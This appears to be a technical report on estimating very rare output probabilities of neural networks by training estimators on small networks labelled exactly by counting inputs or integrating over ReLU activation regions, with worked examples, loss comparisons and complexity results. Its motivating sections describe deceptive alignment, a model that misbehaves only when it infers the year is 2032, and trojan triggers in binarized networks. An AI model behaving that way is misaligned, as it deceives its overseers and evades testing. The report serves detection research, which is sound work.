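# Training estimators of rare neural-network outputs on small networks with exactly known probabilities

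## Why rare outputs lack labels and how small networks could supply them

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output using many adjustable parameters called weights. Engineers usually judge a network's average performance by running it on many inputs and counting how often it goes wrong. This works well for common errors but not for very rare ones. If a network produces some output once in a billion inputs, a test on a million inputs will almost certainly miss it, and the tester cannot tell whether the true rate is one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero.

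Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating such rates anyway. An estimator takes a network, a distribution of inputs and an event, and returns an estimate of the event's probability. Researchers have designed estimators by hand using probability theory. One could also train an estimator by fitting its parameters to examples with known probabilities, but nobody knows these probabilities for rare events in networks of practical size. Very small networks might supply the examples, because a computer can calculate their output probabilities exactly. No published work seems to have trained an estimator this way for rare outputs, though several papers have done parts of it.

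### The quantity and why anyone wants it

The formal statement comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Let M be the network, let x be an input drawn from a distribution D, and let C be a yes-or-no property of outputs, equal to 1 when the output has the property and 0 when it does not. The quantity to estimate is

P(C(M(x)) = 1).

Only the input x is random, since M always returns the same output for the same input. C must be something a computer can evaluate, but Wu and Hilton suggest that even "the network writes buggy code" would qualify if it is defined by how a second language model classifies the output. When the event is rare, here usually with a probability below one in 100,000, P is a tail probability.

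Much of the work on this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm, with C as a detector of such actions. The usual precaution is adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that produce harmful outputs and trains the model on them. This does not address harmful inputs that the team misses. ARC's main worry is deceptive alignment, where a model with harmful aims behaves well as long as it appears to be in training.

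*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a toy example of a model that behaves normally unless its internal computation indicates that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to fake convincing newspapers from 2032, but they can define a broad distribution of documents with names and details filled in at random, a tiny fraction of which would convince the model. An estimator that uses the model's weights might then return a probability above zero even though nobody has found a triggering document, and training could reduce that probability. A listener at Hilton's talk asked why the rate on one distribution should be informative about a different, adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same weakness. That seems right, but choosing the distribution D remains a serious problem. ARC also says it does not yet know how to build a detector C with the properties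 it needs. The estimation problem takes both D and C as given.

### What a sampled label costs

Suppose one runs the network on n independent inputs and sees the event k times. The natural estimate of p, the true probability, is k/n. The count k has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p), so the standard deviation of k/n is sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

sqrt((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/sqrt(np) for small p.

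Since np is the expected number of events, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many events occur. An error of 10% requires about 100 events. For p = 10^-9, one such label takes 10^11 runs of the network, and a training set of 100,000 would take 10^16. Even a label with a 50% error needs four events, which takes four billion runs.

When p is far below 1/n, the sample almost certainly contains no events, which makes the estimate exactly 0. Wu and Hilton point out that the estimate then cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) note in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that distinguishing a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 by sampling would take about 2^256 samples, more than any computer will ever draw.

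Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the event is more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. This can save a lot of computation, provided one can find inputs that cause the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs such methods often find none and return zero. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible, but one can easily guess that the string's probability is about 2^-256, because the outputs look random. Labels from importance sampling would therefore be missing, or wrongly zero, for the networks where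 a different sort of estimator would be most useful.

### Hand-designed and learned estimators

A hand-designed estimator follows rules that people have derived from mathematics, with few or no fitted parameters. The simplest rule is to treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. Christiano and his co-authors apply it to a logical circuit with three random input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. If all gates were independent, each of those two would equal 1 with probability 3/8, and the output would equal 1 with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. Running the circuit on all eight possible inputs shows that two of them give a 1, so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%. The estimate is too high because the two gates share an input and therefore tend to agree.

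For neural networks the corresponding method is moment propagation. It starts with the mean and variance of the inputs, and perhaps their covariances, and computes how each layer changes these numbers, without running the network on any inputs. An exact formula gives the effect of a weight matrix on means and covariances, but the nonlinear function then applied to each neuron generally requires an approximation. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues introduced a version that tracks cumulants, statistics that measure, among other things, how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, kept the general scheme and added details that its accuracy depends on. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers, with random weights and Gaussian inputs.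 For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the truth for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N, using about as much computation as N samples would take. This is progress on tail probabilities, but wide random networks are a favourable setting because their activations (the values of the neurons) are nearly Gaussian, and the method relies on that. ARC expects training to create specific departures from Gaussian behaviour that the present algorithm does not track. It suspects that the algorithm will need some form of "advice" about which departures matter in a given network, but it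 has not yet worked out how to produce that advice.

A learned estimator would get its corrections from examples. Statisticians already train networks for a similar purpose. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats the trained network as a function from observed data to an estimate of the unknown parameter, which turns inference into supervised regression. The training pairs come from a simulator that draws a parameter and then generates data from it, so the labels need no extra computation. For rare outputs, it is easy to draw a network at random, but its tail probability remains unknown until somebody computes it.

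Sampling does not solve the labeling problem, because labels estimated from n samples are accurate only for events with probability well above 1/n, and those events don't need a learned estimator. For the rarer events where one would be useful, nearly all of the labels are zero. ARC notes a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into interpretable features. If the training data contain no catastrophic inputs, the autoencoder may never learn the features that would help to predict a catastrophe.

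### The recipe

Small networks offer labels of another kind. The proposal, written as a procedure, has six steps.

1. Draw a small network from a chosen network family, that is, a rule for generating the training networks, such as random weights of a fixed size.
2. Choose an input distribution and an event C.
3. Compute P(C(M(x)) = 1) exactly, by running every possible input or by a closed formula.
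4. Store the weights, the input distribution, the event and the logarithm of the probability.
5. After many repetitions, fit an estimator that predicts the stored log-probability from the other three items.
6. Apply the fitted estimator to a large network, for which step 3 is out of reach.

Step 3 produces an exact label, with no sampling error. A network with 20 binary inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so about a million runs give its exact output distribution. If the inputs are equally likely and only one causes the event, then p = 2^-20, just under one in a million. A sampled label with a relative error of 10% would take about a hundred million runs. Complete counting also distinguishes a very rare event from an impossible one, which sampling cannot do. Step 4 has to leave out impossible events or mark them separately, because zero has no logarithm.

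Step 4 stores a logarithm because tail probabilities span many orders of magnitude, and the difference between 10^-6 and 10^-9 matters even though both are close to zero. The Alignment Research Center's *WhestBench 2026* (2026) provides related public data, but its random networks are for predicting the average activation of each neuron, not tail probabilities.

Small networks can be instructive because their output probabilities, though easy to find by counting, may still be hard to estimate from the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimation methods for trained networks are hard to design even when the networks are tiny. ARC plans to start with random networks and then work out how to adapt its hand-designed methods with each step of training. Training an estimator on small networks would instead use a fitting procedure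 to search for such methods, which requires a sensible measure of error.

### Choosing a training loss

The default choice in regression is squared error, (p − q)^2, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It is a poor choice here. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura-Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which equals zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The table applies both losses to three errors, and adds the squared error of the natural logarithm for comparison.

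| True p | Estimate q | Squared error | Itakura-Saito loss | Squared error of ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 10^-4 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 10^-12 | 5.9 | 48 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-12 | 10^-18 | 992 | 48 |

Squared error can penalize a harmless 2% error on a common event a hundred million times more than a thousandfold overestimate of a rare one. An estimator that gave zero for every event below 10^-5 would have a squared error of at most 10^-10 on each, so training would do little to improve those estimates.

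Squared error in the logarithm avoids this, and the recipe already stores log-probabilities, but it is not a proper scoring rule: an estimator can lower its expected loss by reporting something other than its expectation of p. Suppose an estimator cannot tell two equally common networks apart, and the event has probability 10^-5 in one and 10^-9 in the other. The Itakura-Saito loss is minimised by their average, about 5 × 10^-6. Squared error in the logarithm is minimised by their geometric mean, 10^-7, which is fifty times lower than the average risk. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) gives the general conditions for a learned estimator to converge on the right answer: a strictly proper scoring rule, a flexible enough network and ever more simulated pairs.

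The Itakura-Saito loss also penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates, as the last two rows show. That may suit a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, but it could make training unstable. The slope of the loss with respect to ln q is 1 − p/q. For an overestimate the slope never exceeds 1, while for the thousandfold underestimate in the table it is −999, so a few bad underestimates could dominate a training step. The loss is also infinite at q = 0. This matters mainly when comparing sampling methods, which can return zero, whereas an estimator that outputs a log-probability cannot. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stays finite at q = 0 and has an adjustable asymmetry, with squared error (up to a constant factor) and Itakura-Saito as special cases. The asymmetry affects both kinds of estimator and can change which one scores better.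 Parulekar and Liu found that an estimator that tends to overestimate beat its rival under Itakura-Saito but lost to it under squared error in the logarithm.

Training on sampled outcomes instead of exact labels works poorly when the event is too rare to appear in the training set. One could run each network once, record y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if not, and train the estimate q with a proper scoring rule. Leaving out terms that do not contain q, the loss is y/q + ln q, and its average is smallest when q equals the true probability p. But with p near 10^-9 and a hundred million runs in total, about nine training sets in ten would contain no events. The loss is then ln q for every example, and it falls without limit as q approaches zero.

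### Three gaps between the training set and its use

An estimator trained on exact labels with a suitable loss should do well on new networks from the same family. Its purpose, though, is to transfer, which means staying accurate on networks outside that family. The networks of practical interest differ from those whose output probabilities can be found exactly by counting in their size, in how rare the important events are, and in their mechanism, the way their internal parts combine to produce the output.

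An estimator can accept a larger network than those it was trained on if it works through the network layer by layer, but not if it reads a fixed-length list of weights. A network's statistics also change with its size. In the random networks that Wu, Lecomte and their co-authors analyse, the typical covariance between two different neurons shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), where n is the width of the layer. This is roughly 1/4 at width 16 and 1/64 at width 4,096, so an estimator trained on narrow networks would have learned to correct for dependences that largely fade in wide ones. Wu and colleagues also conjecture an error bound that grows with the ratio of depth to width, so a larger network may be harder to estimate if it is deeper, but not necessarily if it is only wider.

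Exact counting also limits how rare a labeled output can be. With k equally likely binary inputs, the smallest positive probability is 2^-k, so 20 inputs reach only about 10^-6, and reaching 10^-9 takes 30 inputs and about a billion runs per network. Unequal input probabilities lower this minimum, because the least likely combination of inputs then has a probability below 2^-k. The target probabilities may be much smaller. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10^-6, which gives 10^-18. Another ARC example has twenty features, each active one time in a hundred, which gives 10^-40. An estimator whose labels end at 10^-9 would have to extrapolate across thirty-one orders of magnitude to reach that probability.

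The difference in mechanism is the hardest to measure because it has no obvious scale. In a wide random network, an output becomes extreme when many small contributions happen to point the same way. In Hilton's 2032 example, three particular neurons might each check a detail of the input, with the bad behaviour following only if all three fire at once. Two networks could have the same size and tail probability but different mechanisms. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states the corresponding limit for learned estimators in statistics. Its approximation is "valid only over the support of the training simulator", so its accuracy depends on how broadly the simulator covers the plausible cases. In the recipe, the simulator is the network family of step 1. A million more random networks would add a million exact labels but might still include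 no network whose extreme output requires three particular neurons to fire together.

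## Networks with binary inputs, labelled by counting

If a network's input consists of n bits, a computer can find the probability of any output by running the network on all 2^n possible inputs and adding up the probabilities of those that produce that output. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each input has probability 2^-n, so the output's probability is the number of inputs that produce it divided by 2^n.

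Labelling by counting works for any kind of network, though each run of a larger network takes more compute. Each extra fair bit doubles the number of runs and halves the smallest nonzero probability a label can have.

With fair bits, brute force takes at best a hundredth as many runs as sampling a label with a 10% error, and only when a single input causes the event. The two take equally many runs if 100 inputs cause it, and sampling takes fewer if more do. Reaching much lower probabilities with the same number of runs requires changing the input distribution.

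### Biased bits

Suppose each of the n input bits independently equals 1 with probability q. An input with k ones has probability q^k (1 − q)^(n−k), and the computer adds up these probabilities instead of counting inputs. With 20 bits and q = 0.1, the all-ones input has probability 10^-20, and brute force still takes only about a million runs.

This is enough to reach the probabilities in ARC's examples, so a training set can include extremely rare events. The hypothetical catastrophe with probability 10^-18 can be represented with 18 bits and q = 0.1, if each of its three conditions is that six particular bits all equal 1. Brute force then takes only 262,144 runs. The example with twenty features, which gives 10^-40, needs 20 bits with q = 0.01. These toy versions leave out the computation that produces the features, because here the features are the inputs. A real network may use many layers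 to compute from raw text whether a feature is present.

One pass through the inputs gives the answer for every value of q. If c_k is the number of inputs with exactly k ones that cause the event, then

P(q) = Σ c_k q^k (1 − q)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n.

The computer only has to store n + 1 counts, from which it can produce any number of labels. These labels all describe the same network, so they add less variety than labels from different networks.

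### Two units that share bits

A small network with two hidden units illustrates what an estimator could learn from such labels. Each unit computes ReLU(K − 8), where K is the number of ones among its ten fair bits and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit outputs 2 if all ten bits are 1, which has probability 1/1,024. It outputs 1 if exactly nine are, which has probability 10/1,024, and otherwise it outputs 0. The network fires if the two outputs add up to at least 3.

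If the units read different bits, the network has 20 inputs. In 10 of the 2^20 cases the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, in another 10 it is the other way round, and in one case both output 2. The probability that the network fires is therefore 21/1,048,576, or about 2.0 × 10^-5. If the units read the same ten bits, their outputs are always equal, so the sum is 0, 2 or 4, and the network fires only if all ten bits are 1, which has probability 1/1,024. Each unit's output has the same distribution in both networks, but the probabilities of firing differ by a factor of about 49.

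The units could also share some of their bits. If they share s bits, the network has 20 − s input bits. The network fires when one unit has ten ones and the other has at most one zero among the 10 − s bits that it does not share. That can happen in 11 − s ways. Either unit can be the one with ten ones, so we double this count, then subtract one because doubling counts the all-ones input twice. The network therefore fires on 21 − 2s inputs, with probability (21 − 2s)/2^(20−s).

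| Shared bits | Total inputs | Inputs that fire the network | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21 | 2.0 × 10^-5 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 3.6 × 10^-5 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 3.4 × 10^-4 |
| 9 | 11 | 3 | 1.5 × 10^-3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9.8 × 10^-4 |

Sharing a single bit nearly doubles the probability. The probability is highest with nine shared bits and falls when the units share the tenth, because a single zero then lowers both units to 1 and their sum to 2. With nine shared bits, a zero in an unshared bit lowers only one unit, so the sum is still 3.

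A simple form of moment propagation, which computes the mean and variance of the sum correctly and then treats the sum as Gaussian, does very badly here. It estimates a probability of about 10^-73 for separate bits and about 10^-37 for identical ones. It also gives a higher probability for ten shared bits than for nine, because the variance keeps growing with the overlap. A better estimator has to use the pattern of connections, and a set of labelled networks with varying overlaps would at least give a fitting procedure examples to learn from.

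### Counting without running every input

Brute force becomes impractical somewhere between 30 and 40 bits. Several methods can go further by treating many inputs at once.

The simplest method is dynamic programming over partial sums. A unit's output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs, and if the weights are small integers, many inputs give the same sum. The computer goes through the bits one at a time and keeps a table of how many settings of the bits so far give each partial sum. For the hidden unit above, the final table has 11 entries, although there are 1,024 possible inputs. For two units, the table needs an entry for each pair of partial sums. Two units that receive the same 100 bits with weights of 1 or −1 have at most 101^2 = 10,201 such pairs, so about a million operations are enough to count over all 2^100 inputs. Biased bits are no harder to handle, because the table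 can hold probabilities instead of counts. The method fails for wide layers because the table can become too large. With ten units, it could have 101^10 entries, or about 10^20.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that uses a similar shortcut. Each node tests one bit and has two outgoing arrows, one for 0 and one for 1, and the end nodes give the output. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram merges them. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C = 0, the neuron outputs 1 when A or B is 1, which has probability 3/4. If C = 1, it outputs 1 only when both are 1, which has probability 1/4. The overall probability is the average, 1/2. Counting on a larger diagram repeats this averaging from the end nodes back to the start, with a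 weighted average if the bits are biased, so it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

The difficulty is keeping the diagram small. For a neuron with n inputs and integer weights, Shi and colleagues bound the number of nodes by a multiple of nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For arbitrary real weights, the bound is proportional to 2^(n/2). A program then has to combine the neurons' diagrams into one for the whole network, which can grow exponentially.

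A third approach translates the network into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) built a tool called NPAQ that does this, described in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. The translation introduces extra variables, which can make the count too high. For instance, the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 2 has one solution, x1 = x3 = 1, but the formula that encodes it has two, because one of the extra variables can take either value. Baluta and colleagues prove that counting only distinct settings of the original variables gives the correct number for their encoding.

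Counting the solutions exactly is often too slow, so NPAQ uses an approximate counter. The counter adds random parity constraints, each requiring a randomly chosen set of variables to contain an odd number of ones, or an even number. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions, and the counter adds them until few enough solutions remain for a solver to list. If it has added m constraints, its estimate is the number of remaining solutions multiplied by 2^m. With NPAQ's default settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%.

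Such a count has random error, but unlike a sampled label, it has the same guarantee on relative error for a very rare event as for a common one. An error of a factor of 1.8 changes the natural logarithm of a probability by about 0.6, which is tolerable in a training set whose log-probabilities range over dozens of units. The 20% chance of a larger error is more of a concern, though more computing time can reduce it.

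### Why counting is hard in general

No method is likely to work quickly on every network. Baluta and colleagues prove that counting the inputs on which a network has a given property is #P-hard, even when the network's weights are all 1 or −1. #P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions something has, where checking a proposed solution is easy. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

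A network can represent a logical formula. For the formula (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D), the network has one hidden unit for each bracket, which outputs 1 if at least one of the three conditions inside holds, and an output unit that outputs 1 if both hidden units do. The network then outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, here 12 of the 16. The same construction works for a formula with thousands of brackets, so a fast way to count the inputs on which a network outputs 1 would also count the solutions to a formula, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

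Approximate counting is still hard in the worst case, because an estimate within a fixed factor has to distinguish zero solutions from one, which amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution. Baluta and colleagues note that no randomised algorithm can always do this quickly unless NP and RP, two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, are equal. NPAQ relies on solvers that are often fast in practice but can take exponential time.

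Restricting the networks does not necessarily help either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a counting problem is #P-complete (#P-hard and in #P) for ReLU networks only three units wide. Dynamic programming worked on the narrow network above because it had a single hidden layer and small integer weights, but counting can be hard for a deep network even if it is narrow. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision, does not make it easier to decide whether a network satisfies a property. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends #P-hardness to recurrent networks, where the problem is to compute a volume of continuous inputs instead of a count.

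These worst-case results concern networks of growing size, and they do not rule out counting for a particular network with 30 inputs or a larger one with convenient structure. However, a training set limited to networks where counting is feasible will be a biased selection, which can affect how well the trained estimators transfer to other networks.

### What researchers have counted in binarized networks

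Much of the published work on counting concerns binarized neural networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1 and every neuron has only two possible outputs. Engineers developed them for devices with little memory. They suit counting because each neuron computes whether at least k of n conditions hold.

Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ on 84 such networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. The inputs were census records with 66 binary features or images of handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. NPAQ solved 93.2% of 1,056 counting problems within 12 hours and 97.1% within 24. All its counts are approximate. On one census problem, tightening the tolerance from a factor of 1.8 to 1.1 raised the running time from 0.27 to 3.23 hours and changed the natural logarithm of the count by only 0.09.

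Some of these problems involved trojans, hidden trigger patterns that are supposed to make a network give an output the attacker chose. This is fairly close to the safety problem that motivates low probability estimation. NPAQ estimated how many of the 2^96 images containing the trigger produced the chosen output. In principle, the method could detect a single such image, a probability of about 10^-29. But the reported shares ranged from 0.15% to about 70%, all large enough to measure by sampling. The running time did not depend much on the number of solutions, which is encouraging for rare events, but these networks did not really test the method on them.

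Other problems asked how many images within a few pixel changes of a given image the network misclassifies. These involved at most 75 million images each, yet they accounted for 26 of NPAQ's 31 timeouts. At ten billion multiplications and additions a second, a reasonable rate for one processor core, running the largest network on all 75 million images would take about six minutes and give the exact count, so a day of approximate counting is hard to justify.

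Shi and colleagues obtained exact results for much larger input spaces. They trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same filter across an image, to tell apart two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The weights were ordinary real numbers, but the neurons had binary outputs. They converted a network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy into a diagram that represented its output on all 2^256 possible images. The diagram had 5,900 nodes and used a more compact format than a BDD. From such diagrams, they calculated the minimum number of pixels that must change to alter the classification, averaged over all possible images. For two networks of similar accuracy that distinguished 1 from 2, the averages were 11.77 and 3.62.

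The diagrams probably stayed small because each neuron in the first layer takes only nine pixels as input. A neuron that takes all 256 is harder to turn into a diagram. Shi and colleagues tried single neurons with weights rounded to various numbers of digits. Two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. That would exclude many networks trained in the usual way, unless one rounded their weights first, and the label would then describe the rounded network.

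*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) built exact decision diagrams for binarized networks. The table compares some of its running times with rough brute-force estimates, again assuming ten billion multiplications and additions a second. The first four rows cover every possible input. The last two cover all images that differ from a given image in at most six pixels, with running times averaged over ten images.

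| Layer sizes | Inputs to count | BDD4BNN | Brute force (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 32, 10 | 65,536 | 0.78 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 65,536 | 28 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 64, 10, 10 | 1.8 × 10^19 | over 8 hours (stopped) | 43,000 years |
| 100, 100, 10 | 1.3 × 10^9 | out of memory | 23 minutes |
| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 4 minutes | 31 years |

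For complete input spaces, the diagrams gave no advantage over brute force at any size where they finished. They did much better on the region in the last row, where an event caused by one image would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-15 and the diagram would give that probability exactly in a few minutes. Changing six pixels can move a first-layer neuron's sum by at most 12, so many of the 30 neurons probably never change their output, which leaves few combinations to track. The method could not handle the network with 100 first-layer neurons, even though that network's region contained far fewer images.

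Zhang and colleagues also used their exact counts to check NPAQ. Of 115 estimates, 89 were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. NPAQ's guarantee implies at least 92 on average, but the difference is small enough to be chance. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ on these problems.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) improved the approximate approach in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Their counter handles each neuron directly instead of translating it into many small logical clauses, and it can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. They tested it on 960 of the pixel-change problems from the NPAQ work, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The counter solved 868 problems without certificates and 832 with them, and the checker confirmed 827 of the 832. Of two exact counters tested for comparison, one solved 424 problems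 and the other solved none.

This is clear progress among counting programs, but the benchmark is again small enough for brute force. By the same arithmetic as above, one core could answer all 960 problems exactly in about six hours. The new counter may well be better than brute force on larger input regions, where it would matter for labels, but the benchmark does not test this. Some later work, such as *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), searches for a misclassified input rather than counting them.

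### What a training set would cost

Brute force seems the best place to start for a training set of small networks. The table gives the time it takes on a single core, at the same speed as before, for networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and one output.

| Input bits | Smallest probability, fair bits | Smallest probability, q = 0.1 | Time for one network | Time for 100,000 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
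| 20 | 10^-6 | 10^-20 | 0.2 seconds | 5 hours |
| 30 | 10^-9 | 10^-30 | 3.6 minutes | 250 days |
| 40 | 10^-12 | 10^-40 | 3 days | 810 years |

The 20-bit training set takes almost no computing time to produce, and a few hundred cores could produce the 30-bit one in a day. Moving to 40 bits just to reach lower probabilities would be a poor use of computing time, since biased bits do that with less computation. However, more bits also allow more complicated networks, which might justify having fewer examples.

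Drawing networks at random and asking whether the output is 1 would waste most of this effort. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard and Skalse, 2019) studies the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The paper proves that if the weights are random and there is no constant term, the number of inputs that give a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With 20 fair bits, a probability above zero but below 10^-5 requires between 1 and 10 such inputs. About one perceptron in 100,000 meets this condition, so the five-hour training set would contain roughly one rare event if all its networks behaved like this. The paper also proves that adding ReLU layers makes functions that give one output far more often than the other more common, which would help somewhat.

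A better choice is to define the event after running the network. If the output is a real number, the computer can sort the million outputs and set one threshold that only the highest output exceeds, another that the top ten exceed, and so on. Each network then provides both rare and common events without being run again. With random weights, though, most of the rare events will come from many small contributions that happen to add up. To include networks like the one with shared bits, the designer has to build that structure into the network family or train the networks on tasks that produce it.

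Brute-force counting is infeasible for any network with many inputs, however simple the network is otherwise. A sequence of ten tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible values. Dynamic programming and decision diagrams can handle more inputs, but only if the network has coarse weights and either narrow layers or local connections. Networks with continuous inputs require integration instead of counting.

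Having few inputs also limits what a rare event can depend on. In a 20-bit network, a rare event can require three conditions to hold at once, but if they use separate bits, each can depend on only six or seven. An estimator can still learn from such networks how conditions combine, including what happens when they overlap, but the networks are too small for a condition as complicated as recognising from a newspaper that the year is 2032.

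## Small ReLU networks with continuous inputs, labelled by integration

A program cannot run a network on every real-valued input, because there are infinitely many, but it can divide a ReLU network's inputs into finitely many regions and handle them one at a time. Each neuron is either active, passing a positive number on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. The list of active neurons is called the activation pattern, and all inputs that produce the same pattern form an activation region. On each region, the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant. The number of regions is finite because finitely many neurons can produce only finitely many patterns.

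### From regions to a probability

Suppose the event is that the network's output f(x) exceeds a threshold T. The calculation has three steps.

1. List the activation patterns that occur. For a pattern s, each neuron gives one linear inequality that x must satisfy. Together these inequalities define the region R_s, a polytope (a shape with flat sides, which may extend to infinity). On R_s the output equals a_s·x + b_s, where the network's weights determine a_s and b_s.
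2. Intersect each region with the event. This adds one more linear inequality, a_s·x + b_s > T, so the result is again a polytope.
3. Integrate the density p(x) of the inputs over each of these polytopes and add up the results.

Written as a formula, this is

P(f(x) > T) = Σ_s ∫ p(x) dx, with each integral over the part of R_s where a_s·x + b_s > T.

For step 1, a program can start with the whole input space and cut it along the line or plane where the first neuron switches on. For each subsequent neuron, it checks whether that neuron's cut passes through each existing piece. Each check is a linear program, a standard and fast calculation that tests whether a set of linear inequalities has a common solution. The same method works for neurons in later layers, because their inputs are linear on each piece produced by the earlier layers.

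### Two units and a threshold of 5

A simple example is a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). The inputs are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), and the event is that the output exceeds 5. The two ReLUs have four activation patterns.

| Active units | Output | Where the event happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Nowhere | 0 |
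| First only | x1 | x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 0 | 1.4 × 10^-7 |
| Second only | x2 | x2 > 5 and x1 ≤ 0 | 1.4 × 10^-7 |
| Both | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 > 5, both positive | 2.034 × 10^-4 |

When only the first unit is active, the probability is P(x1 > 5) × 1/2, or half of 2.87 × 10^-7. When both are active, the output is x1 + x2. Without the restriction to positive inputs, this sum would be Gaussian with variance 2 and would exceed 5 with probability P(Z > 5/√2) = 2.035 × 10^-4, where Z is standard normal. That figure includes cases in which one input is negative but the sum still exceeds 5, so we subtract their total probability, about 4 × 10^-8. Adding the four rows gives 2.04 × 10^-4, and 99.9% of it comes from the region where both units are active.

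The Gaussian approximation of simple moment propagation is again inaccurate, even with the output's true mean and variance. Each ReLU has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so the output has mean 0.798 and standard deviation 0.826. The threshold is then 5.09 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of 1.8 × 10^-7, about 1,100 times too low. This happens because the ReLUs set half of their inputs to zero, which shrinks the output's overall standard deviation. Large outputs come almost entirely from the region where neither ReLU outputs zero, and there the output varies like a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.41.

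Small changes to the weights can change the probability greatly. If both units read x1, the output is 2·ReLU(x1), which exceeds 5 with probability P(x1 > 2.5) = 6.2 × 10^-3. If the second unit reads −x1 instead, the output is the absolute value of x1 and the probability falls to 5.7 × 10^-7, about 11,000 times lower. Each unit on its own has the same output distribution in all these networks, so the networks can be distinguished only by their connections, as with the units that shared bits.

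### How the cost grows

A layer of N neurons makes N flat cuts through the input space. With d inputs, the cuts produce at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d) pieces, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. A second layer of the same width can divide each piece into up to that many smaller pieces. The table gives the upper limits for layers of 32 neurons.

| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
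|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 280,000 |
| 5 | 243,000 | 5.9 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

A particular network may have far fewer regions than the limit. Adding inputs raises the limit more than adding neurons does. Doubling the width of a single layer multiplies the limit by about 4 with two inputs and by about 34 with five. Adding layers also raises the limit quickly, since each layer multiplies the count.

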